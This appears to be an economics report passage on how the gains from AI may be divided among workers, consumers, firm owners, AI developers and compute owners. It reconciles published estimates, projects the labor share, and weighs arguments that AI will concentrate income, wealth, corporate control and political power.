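| Total output | 100 | 468 |

Output more than quadruples, while wages fall by 53 percent and the labor share drops below 7 percent. If AI suppliers compete, most of the 282 they receive covers the cost of building and running the machines, so the owners of scarce inputs get most of the pure gain. If one company controlled the best AI, it could also keep a large rent. Workers could still benefit by owning shares or land, but not through their pay.

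The remaining human tasks matter a great deal before this limit. If AI did 99 percent of tasks and the last 1 percent were essential and hard to replace, the people who did them would be very valuable under Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model. This does not establish how much of the workforce could do those tasks. Some work may also stay with people because customers want a human, as with a priest or a live musician.

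### What competitive models leave out

Most of these models assume that AI suppliers compete on price, that firms do not gain pricing power and that workers earn no more than they could elsewhere. Wabenga Yango includes a markup of about 11 percent, but it is fixed, so AI can't raise it. In the earlier example, AI takes over tasks worth 3 percent of output at a 27 percent lower cost. If there were only one supplier and it charged as much as the displaced workers cost, deploying firms would save nothing.

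| Case | Output | Wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing suppliers, capital fixed | +0.8% | −4% | 57% |
| Competing suppliers, capital adjusts | +7.0% | +1.7% | 57% |
| One supplier, capital adjusts | +5.3% | 0 | 57% |

In the last row, output rises by 5.3 percent, just enough to keep wages from falling. The supplier collects a rent of about 0.8 percent of output, and owners receive an ordinary return on the extra capital. The labor share is the same in all three cases, so an analyst could not use it to tell which had occurred.

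Jackson and Kanik let the monopolist choose its price. It raises the price of AI and sells less, which slows adoption. Compared with the outcome under competition, replaceable workers lose less, AI's builders gain less and total output is lower. When firms start to adopt AI, the monopolist's profit is too small to compensate the replaceable workers for their losses, but it eventually becomes large enough. Aghion and Bunel warn that a few large companies already dominate data and computing power and could keep innovative rivals out, which would make their growth estimate too high.

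Bargaining changes the size of the gain as well as the split. Suppose a unionized worker earns $30 an hour but would earn and produce $25 an hour elsewhere, and a machine can do her work for $27. Replacing her saves the firm $3 an hour, which a forecaster using Hulten's rule, and so assuming competitive markets, would record as a productivity gain. But the worker loses $5, so the economy is $2 worse off, because it has used $27 of resources to free labor worth $25.

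## Reconciling the estimates to forecast concentration of power

Task-based models can produce almost any split of the gains, so a forecast needs to start from measured figures. Four circulate widely. Danish chatbot users received 3 to 7 percent of their productivity gain as pay. In AI-exposed US industries, labor received 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. Consumers captured about 92 percent of the value of AI tools, on the published figures. Anthropic spent about half of its revenue on computing power. These shares add up to more than 170 percent, so they can't all be shares of the same gain.

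### What each figure divides

| Headline figure | Gain being divided | Population and period | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–7% to workers' pay (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025 version) | Working time that chatbot users say they save | Users in 11 Danish occupations, late 2024 | People whom firms did not hire, free time, lower prices, AI suppliers |
| 29 cents per dollar to labor (Makridis and Johnston) | Extra value added in more exposed industries | Nearly all US employers, 2017–2024 | Industry-wide price cuts, AI fees, consumers' own use of AI |
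| Most of the value to consumers (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Users' surplus from AI tools plus suppliers' revenue | US users aged 18 to 64 in March 2026, against worldwide revenue for 2025 | Gains of firms that use AI, changes in pay, suppliers' costs |
| About half of revenue to compute (Anthropic's accounts) | One developer's revenue | Customers worldwide, 2026 | Everything customers gain beyond the fee, compute owners' costs |

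All four estimates can hold in the same economy. Suppose households pay $8 billion a year for AI tools and get $92 billion of surplus from them. Firms pay another $20 billion for AI, and their value added after that payment rises from $1,000 billion to $1,100 billion. Their wage bill rises from $600 billion to $629 billion. Existing staff save 3 percent of their time and get a 0.15 percent raise, which accounts for $0.9 billion of the wage increase. The other $28.1 billion pays additional workers. AI developers collect $28 billion in total and spend half of it on compute.

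| Who receives it | $ billion | Share of all receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers, from using AI themselves | 92 | 42% |
| Workers | 29 | 13% |
| Owners of deploying firms, lenders, landlords and tax authorities | 71 | 32% |
| AI developers, after paying for compute | 14 | 6% |
| Compute owners | 14 | 6% |

Consumers receive 92 percent of the value of the tools they use directly, but only 42 percent of the total. The table also counts receipts, which are larger than gains because AI suppliers have costs and most of the additional workers gave up another job.

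### Where the estimates disagree

The gap between the pay estimates is smaller than the one between 29 and 5 percent. Makridis and Johnston checked their result against a large government survey and found that by 2023 and 2024, one standard deviation more AI exposure had raised hourly wages by 1.0 to 1.1 percent. Dividing that by their 5.9 percent rise in output per worker gives a pass-through of about 18 percent. This is above the Danish estimate of 3 to 7 percent, but the Danish payroll records are too noisy to rule it out. Both studies also find that workers gain mostly by changing occupation. The Danish gains went to people who did so, and the US wage effect grows substantially when the researchers count moves between occupations as well as raises within them.

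The larger dispute is about how much, if at all, AI has raised output and employment. Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire more or fewer people than others. In the US study, employment rose by 3.9 percent and output by 7 to 10 percent. The first of two explanations Makridis and Johnston offer for the difference is that 82 percent of Danish workers have collective agreements, against about 12 percent of Americans. This explanation is weak because Danish pay did not move in occupations without central bargaining either, and Humlum and Vestergaard point out that hiring and firing cost about as little in Denmark as in the United States.

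Their other explanation, that comparing similar workers or workplaces can't detect growth from new firms, is better. US employer records do include firms that open and close. Surveys of executives at existing firms would also miss this growth, which could help explain why those surveys report an average effect on sales per employee of only 0.29 percent. A researcher could test this by checking how much of the extra output came from workplaces that opened after 2020. If most of it came from older ones, the pandemic would be a better explanation than AI.

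The consumer figure is uncertain for a different reason. It depends on hypothetical survey answers about giving up AI for one month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that people might want more than twelve times the one-month amount to give it up for a year, which would make the surplus larger. Newer revenue figures reduce the consumers' share, down to 73 percent on the broadest count. The largest unknown in the split is how much consumers gain from lower prices at firms that use AI, which nobody has yet measured and none of the four headline figures includes.

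### Deciding what "power" means

A forecast that AI will concentrate power could refer to income, wealth, control of compute or political influence. Income is what a group receives each year, and wealth is what it owns. Control of compute is the ability to decide what a large stock of AI chips does and who may use it. Political influence is the ability to change what governments do. A checkable forecast needs to specify one of these measures, a group and a date, as in "in 2036, five companies will own more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power".

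Labor's share of income, the distribution of wealth, and control of the most capable AI systems can change independently. If pension funds owned most AI companies, labor's share of income could fall sharply while wealth stayed widely spread. A few people could also gain control of the most capable AI systems without any change in the labor share. A forecaster who used the labor share as a general measure of power would miss this second case, so the projection below covers only income.

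### Projecting the labor share

Let output start at 1, with labor receiving the share s. AI adds output of g, and labor receives the fraction m of that addition, the marginal labor share. Labor then has s + m·g out of a total of 1 + g:

labor share = (s + m·g) / (1 + g)

If the labor share starts at 60 percent (s) and output doubles (g = 1), it stays at 60 percent when workers receive 60 percent of the added output (m). It falls to 44.5 percent when they receive 29 percent, and to 32.5 percent when they receive 5 percent.

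In this formula, g is only the growth that AI adds beyond what would have occurred without it. The table starts from a labor share of 60 percent and applies several forecasts. Its first two rows convert productivity gains into output growth by assuming that investment catches up.

| Output that AI adds in ten years | m = 29% | m = 5% | m = −10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (Acemoglu) | 59.6% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
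| 11% (Aghion and Bunel) | 56.9% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| 34% (economy grows 5% a year instead of 2%) | 52.1% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| 100% (output doubles) | 44.5% | 32.5% | 25.0% |

If growth is as slow as Acemoglu expects, the choice of m changes the forecast labor share by less than half a percentage point. If output reaches twice what it would have been with 2 percent annual growth, the choice of m changes the labor share by almost 20 points. People who expect very different labor shares may therefore agree about how AI's gains are split and disagree only about growth. Output would reach that doubled level in about 24 years if the economy grew 5 percent a year, and in about 9 years at 10 percent.

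Both s and m have to come from the same definition of the labor share. Makridis and Johnston use a round figure of 60 percent for their industries, while the official US figure for nonfarm business is 52.7 percent. Starting from 52.7 percent, their wage and output effects give an m of 25 percent, and doubling output lowers the labor share to 39 percent. If m stayed at 60 percent, the labor share would rise from that starting point.

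### Falling shares and falling pay

Total pay is s + m·g, so it falls below its no-AI path only if m is negative. In *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok calculates how far the labor share can fall before workers as a group are worse off than they would be without AI. If AI raises growth from 2 to 5 percent a year for ten years, the share can fall from 60 to about 45 percent. With 10 percent growth, it can fall to 28 percent. The formula gives the same shares when m is zero.

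Tabarrok also describes three scenarios for the next ten years. The last column converts each one into a marginal labor share.

| Scenario | Growth a year | Labor share after ten years | Transfer needed to make workers whole | Implied m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, following Acemoglu | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP | Below −100% |
| Optimist, with new tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None | About 13% |
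| Techno-optimist, following Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP | About −10% |

In the pessimist's scenario the labor share barely falls, but workers lose more than a dollar for each dollar that AI adds, so the added output is too small to compensate them fully. The techno-optimist's scenario has the lowest labor share by far, yet a transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP would restore workers' total income. Tabarrok acknowledges that individual workers could still lose heavily. The transfer also depends on a government being willing and able to collect it from the people who had gained, which those who warn about concentration of power dispute.

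### Why wage pass-through is not the marginal labor share

An analyst could easily take the Danish 5 percent, use it as m and forecast a labor share of 32.5 percent after output doubles. But pass-through compares two percentages for people who have a job: growth in pay and growth in productivity. The marginal labor share compares dollars and includes people whom firms hire or stop employing. For small changes the two are related by

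m = s × (p·a + n) / (a + n)

where p is pass-through, a is the percentage growth in output per worker and n is the percentage growth in employment. With s at 60 percent, p at 5 percent and output per worker up 3 percent:

| Change in employment | Marginal labor share |
|---|---|
| −1% | −26% |
| 0 | 3% |
| +1% | 17% |

With the same pass-through, workers could lose a quarter of each extra dollar or gain a sixth of it. Putting the US figures in the formula (p at 15 percent, a at 5.9 and n at 3.9) gives an m of 29 percent, so hiring accounts for most of the difference between the Danish and US headline figures. The Danish figure is also based on time saved, and much of that time may never become output.

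An industry's marginal labor share can't be used as the whole country's either, because the additional workers in exposed industries mostly came from other jobs. If all of them left jobs elsewhere with average pay and average output, the country gains about $6.10 of output for each $100 of initial output, instead of $10, and only $0.54 of pay instead of $2.88. The national m is then 9 percent, not 29. It would be higher if the employers they left had to raise pay to keep other staff. Makridis and Johnston say that their study does not follow movement between sectors, so it can't show which case is closer to what happened.

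Wabenga Yango's baseline model gives a similar figure. In it, 10 percent more AI raises output by 1.38 percent and wages by 0.35 percent, and labor starts with 53 percent of output, so m, labor's share of the added output, is about 13 percent. But AI accounts for 20.6 percent of all income in this baseline, far more than today, and the result assumes an elasticity of 2 between AI and labor.

A single year of national statistics is a poor source for m. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, US hourly pay grew 1.5 percent faster than output prices while output per hour grew 2.7 percent, so labor received about 30 percent of the growth per hour. In the following year, pay grew only 0.1 percent faster than prices while output per hour grew 2.4 percent, so labor received about 2 percent. Oil prices explain much of the difference. For the next few years, a range of 10 to 40 percent covers most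 of the estimates for AI, and none is firm enough to justify a narrower range. Over longer periods, m could rise as competition erodes early profits or fall as AI takes over more tasks. Makridis and Johnston leave open whether owners' large share is temporary.

### The case that AI will concentrate power

Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra's 2024 paper *Concentrating Intelligence* argues that the largest AI developer can have the lowest average cost, because training a model is expensive but serving one more customer is cheap. If training costs $6 billion, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $60 from each, while one with 20 million has to recover $300. Korinek and Vipra saw fierce competition at the time, but warned that a few firms could come to dominate the market and then expand into the industries that use their models.

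The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel argue that he was wrong about the past, because machines needed workers. When owners accumulated more machines than workers could use, the return on machines fell and wages rose. Full automation would remove that check, because machines could run other machines. In Patel's summary, the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors would end up owning almost everything.

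*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends the argument to governments. Some states that live on oil revenue invest little in their people because they do not need productive taxpayers. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their income from AI to behave the same way. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, covers culture and the state as well as the economy. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people to work, fight, administer and buy. If AI takes over those roles one at a time, people could lose influence without any single alarming event.

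Together, these works describe a sequence in which a few companies earn large rents, the labor share collapses, the companies' owners accumulate the proceeds, and governments stop needing workers. Several of these steps are doubtful, so the full sequence is less likely than any one of them. But some steps could concentrate power without the others. For example, founders already control some AI companies, even though labor still receives more than half of output.

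### From income to wealth

After depreciation and production taxes, the income that does not go to labor goes to the owners of shares, land and businesses. Suppose the lower-earning 90 percent of households receive 60 percent of pay and 20 percent of other income. With a labor share of 60 percent, they receive 44 percent of all income. If output doubles and m, labor's share of the added income, is 29 percent, their share falls to 38 percent, although their income rises by about 72 percent. If they received 40 percent of other income, their share would fall only from 52 to 49 percent.

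Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, builds this into a model in which households differ in skill and wealth. The return that a household earns on its savings is

R = r + θ × Π / K

where r is the return on ordinary capital, K is the capital stock, Π is the rent from automation and θ is the fraction of that rent that domestic households own. If the rent is 2 percent of the capital stock, raising θ from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 1.2 percentage points to the return. Households with little wealth gain little from it even then.

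Automation lowers households' consumption in Bayraktar's adverse scenario and raises it in a more productive one with broader ownership. Evidence on AI adoption, investment and share ownership puts the United States near the boundary between the two. That finding is less informative because Bayraktar chose many of the parameters to create the two scenarios. In the adverse scenario, which Bayraktar calls a stress test, firms choose about half of the maximum level of automation. At that level, low-skilled workers lose 80 percent of their paid tasks, and the rate at which existing capital wears out triples to about 18 percent a year.

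The long-run case for concentration depends on saving. Suppose machines earn 10 percent a year, one family reinvests 90 percent of its return and everyone else reinvests 60 percent. The family's wealth grows by 9 percent a year and everyone else's by 6 percent, so its share of all wealth doubles roughly every 25 years. After two centuries, a family that started with a thousandth of a percent of the world's wealth would own a few tenths of a percent, and one that started with 1 percent would own most of it. The calculation assumes that no heir spends down the fortune, that no government taxes it and that the return stays the same.

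*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), a reply by the economist Brian Albrecht, argues for keeping the assumptions separate, including those about how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out, who really pays a tax and whether countries can coordinate. Equipment life alone matters a great deal. An owner whose chips last five years has to reinvest about a fifth of their value each year before getting any richer, so a large capital share of gross output can come with modest growth in wealth. The argument Albrecht is replying to also works in full only if the labor share approaches zero, which would not happen if a few essential human tasks remained.

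A more immediate reason to expect concentration is that only some people can earn certain returns. Trammell discusses this privatisation of returns in an interview with Forethought, a research organisation. Before Anthropic's stock-market offering, for example, there was no public market for its shares, so the growth in its value went to founders, staff and private investors. Pension funds may hold some of the shares indirectly, but a worker with a savings account could not buy them.

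### Who holds the votes

A share usually carries a claim on profits and a vote. Anthropic's registration statement separates them.

| Share class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders set up | None | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
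| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic has a single Class F share, which outvotes all other shares combined on questions that go to shareholders generally, however many shares an outside investor buys. But it helps elect only a minority of the board. The trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, chooses the majority. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the trust will run the company once enough founders leave. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose and the people it affects as well as its shareholders' returns.

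Inferring who controls Anthropic from who captures its profits therefore gives the wrong answer. The founders could sell most of their ordinary shares and keep the Class F vote. The cloud and chip companies that hold Class N shares could receive a large part of the profit without electing a director. If they sold to an unrelated buyer, the shares would generally convert to Class A and gain votes, but the new owners would still be in the minority.

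This arrangement protects the company from an investor who wants to drop safety measures for profit, but it also leaves a few people in charge of a powerful technology, and the other shareholders have little chance of removing them. Other AI companies have different structures, so forecasting founders' control across the industry requires checking each company's charter and any outside limits on the founders' control. For example, SpaceX can end its computing contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, and the founders' shares give them no vote on that decision.

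### Who controls the compute

Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle accounted for more than 55 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, their share was slightly over 50 percent because Nvidia's revenue from other customers grew faster. A single quarter does not establish a trend, but the change goes against the simplest version of the concentration forecast.

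Nvidia purchases understate how much computing some companies control. Google's share of those purchases, about 9 percent, was worth roughly $18 billion in 2025, and the company spent another $12 billion to $13 billion on chips of its own design. Purchases can also overstate control, since a cloud company that has rented its chips to a developer for five years can't easily use them for something else. The useful figure for forecasting power is how much computing a company could redirect to its own purposes within a few months.

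*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) proposes a test for when a company's market power becomes private governance, meaning that its contracts and technical choices work like rules that other people can't negotiate. A company's size alone does not satisfy the test. The risk is greatest when people need the service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and have nowhere to appeal.

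Household chatbot users can easily switch providers, but a hospital that has spent three years building its scheduling around one developer's model would find it harder. Marciniak also warns that having several models to choose from can hide dependence on a single supplier, since the models may all run on the same cloud or the same make of chip.

The main objection to Korinek and Vipra's forecast of concentration is competition from rival developers and open-weight models. Several companies still sell models that most users regard as interchangeable, and an open model caps what anyone can charge for the same quality. But if chips became plentiful, one developer could serve many more customers and use its lower average cost to undercut the others. Open-weight models also do not weaken compute owners, because these models need the same hardware.

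Consumers' gains are good evidence against a pessimistic forecast about income or living standards. Tens of millions of people get more from AI tools than they pay, and any surplus on top of the projected labor share makes workers better off than their pay suggests. But consumer surplus doesn't give anyone control. Someone who would have to be paid $124 a month to give up AI is better off with it, but she is also more dependent on the companies that supply it.

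### Whether governments still need workers

Fortune (2026) raises the worry that public finances will suffer if income moves from workers to the owners of data centers. US federal payroll taxes bring in about 6 percent of GDP, according to Marginal Revolution. At the same tax rate, they would bring in about 4.5 percent of GDP if the labor share fell to 44.5 percent, and 3.3 percent if it fell to 32.5 percent. GDP has doubled in both cases, so revenue would still be 48 percent higher than before in the first case and 8 percent higher in the second. A shortfall is therefore likely only if AI reduces total pay or public spending grows as fast as output.

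*The Intelligence Curse* concerns dependence, which can fall while revenue rises. Suppose a government taxes labor income at 25 percent and all other income at 15 percent.

| Labor share | Share of tax revenue that comes from labor |
|---|---|
| 60% | 71% |
| 44.5% | 57% |
| 32.5% | 45% |

In this example, taxes on work still supply almost half of the revenue after output doubles with an m of 5 percent. The comparison with oil states would require a much lower labor share. Governments can also respond to voters who pay little tax on work. Many democracies, for example, pay large pensions to retired people, whose influence does not depend on payroll taxes.

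Making up for workers' lost pay could reduce their political influence. Tabarrok suggests replacing payroll taxes with a broad tax on consumption, which would also reach spending from profits and accumulated wealth. Workers would be better off, but the government would depend less on their work for revenue. If Drago and Laine are right, a later government could then ignore workers more easily, though not if voting rights and courts are what protect people. Nobody has good evidence on whether those protections would hold once a government no longer depends on its citizens' work, because no modern economy has been in that position.

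Trammell and Patel's remedy is larger than Tabarrok's. Economic Forces quotes them as calling a global progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". The two proposals are compatible because they have different aims. Tabarrok's transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP would restore workers' total income after ten years and leave the owners' wealth growing, while the tax is meant to stop wealth from concentrating over generations. The tax has to be global because owners can move machines to a country that taxes them less.

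Competition between countries could also weaken governments' restraint. Trammell's interview with Forethought discusses whether autocracies could outgrow democracies once AI can do nearly all work. A state that spent less on its citizens could invest more in machines. This has been a poor strategy because growth has needed healthy and educated workers, and that would change only if machines could produce growth with almost no workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds risks that tax data can't reveal, such as an army or civil service that no longer needs the cooperation of many people.

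### Indicators that would separate the forecasts

The two sides expect different things from data that already exist or that someone could collect cheaply.

| Indicator | Expected if power is concentrating | Expected if gains are spreading | Recent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor's part of growth per hour, averaged over five years | Below 10% | Close to the labor share | 30% and then 2% in the last two years |
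| Rent for an AI chip of a given age | Stays high as the number of chips grows | Falls quickly | H100 rents rose 40% from October 2025 to spring 2026 |
| Best developers' prices as open-weight models improve | Hold steady | Fall towards the cost of running an open model | Open models had little effect on Opus prices in May 2026 |
| Five largest buyers' share of Nvidia's data-center revenue | Rises | Falls | Over 55% in 2025, slightly over 50% in the latest quarter |
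| Claims on AI profits held by the lower-earning 90 percent | Shrink | Grow | Unknown |
| Taxes on work as a share of government revenue | Fall quickly | Change slowly | US payroll taxes are about 6% of GDP |

Chip rents are hard to interpret because scarcity and market power both raise them. In Wabenga Yango's model, a 10 percent increase in AI capital lowers its rental price by 4.7 percent but raises its share of income by 4 percent of its previous level. Chip owners as a group can therefore earn more even as rents fall. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose tracking both AI capital's share of income and the change in its rental price. They warn that cloud computing distorts these measurements because national accounts can treat a firm's payment for rented AI capital as an ordinary purchase.

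The most direct test of Trammell and Patel's argument is whether machines can make more machines without people. Trammell has described to Forethought ways to measure this. One possible way would be to trace the cost of a new chip, data center or robot back through its suppliers and add up the wages paid at every stage. If labor's share of the total cost stayed near its present level, making more machines would still require more workers, which would support wages even with heavy automation. If it fell steadily towards zero, the limit on capital accumulation that held in the past would be disappearing, perhaps years before the change showed up in the national labor share.
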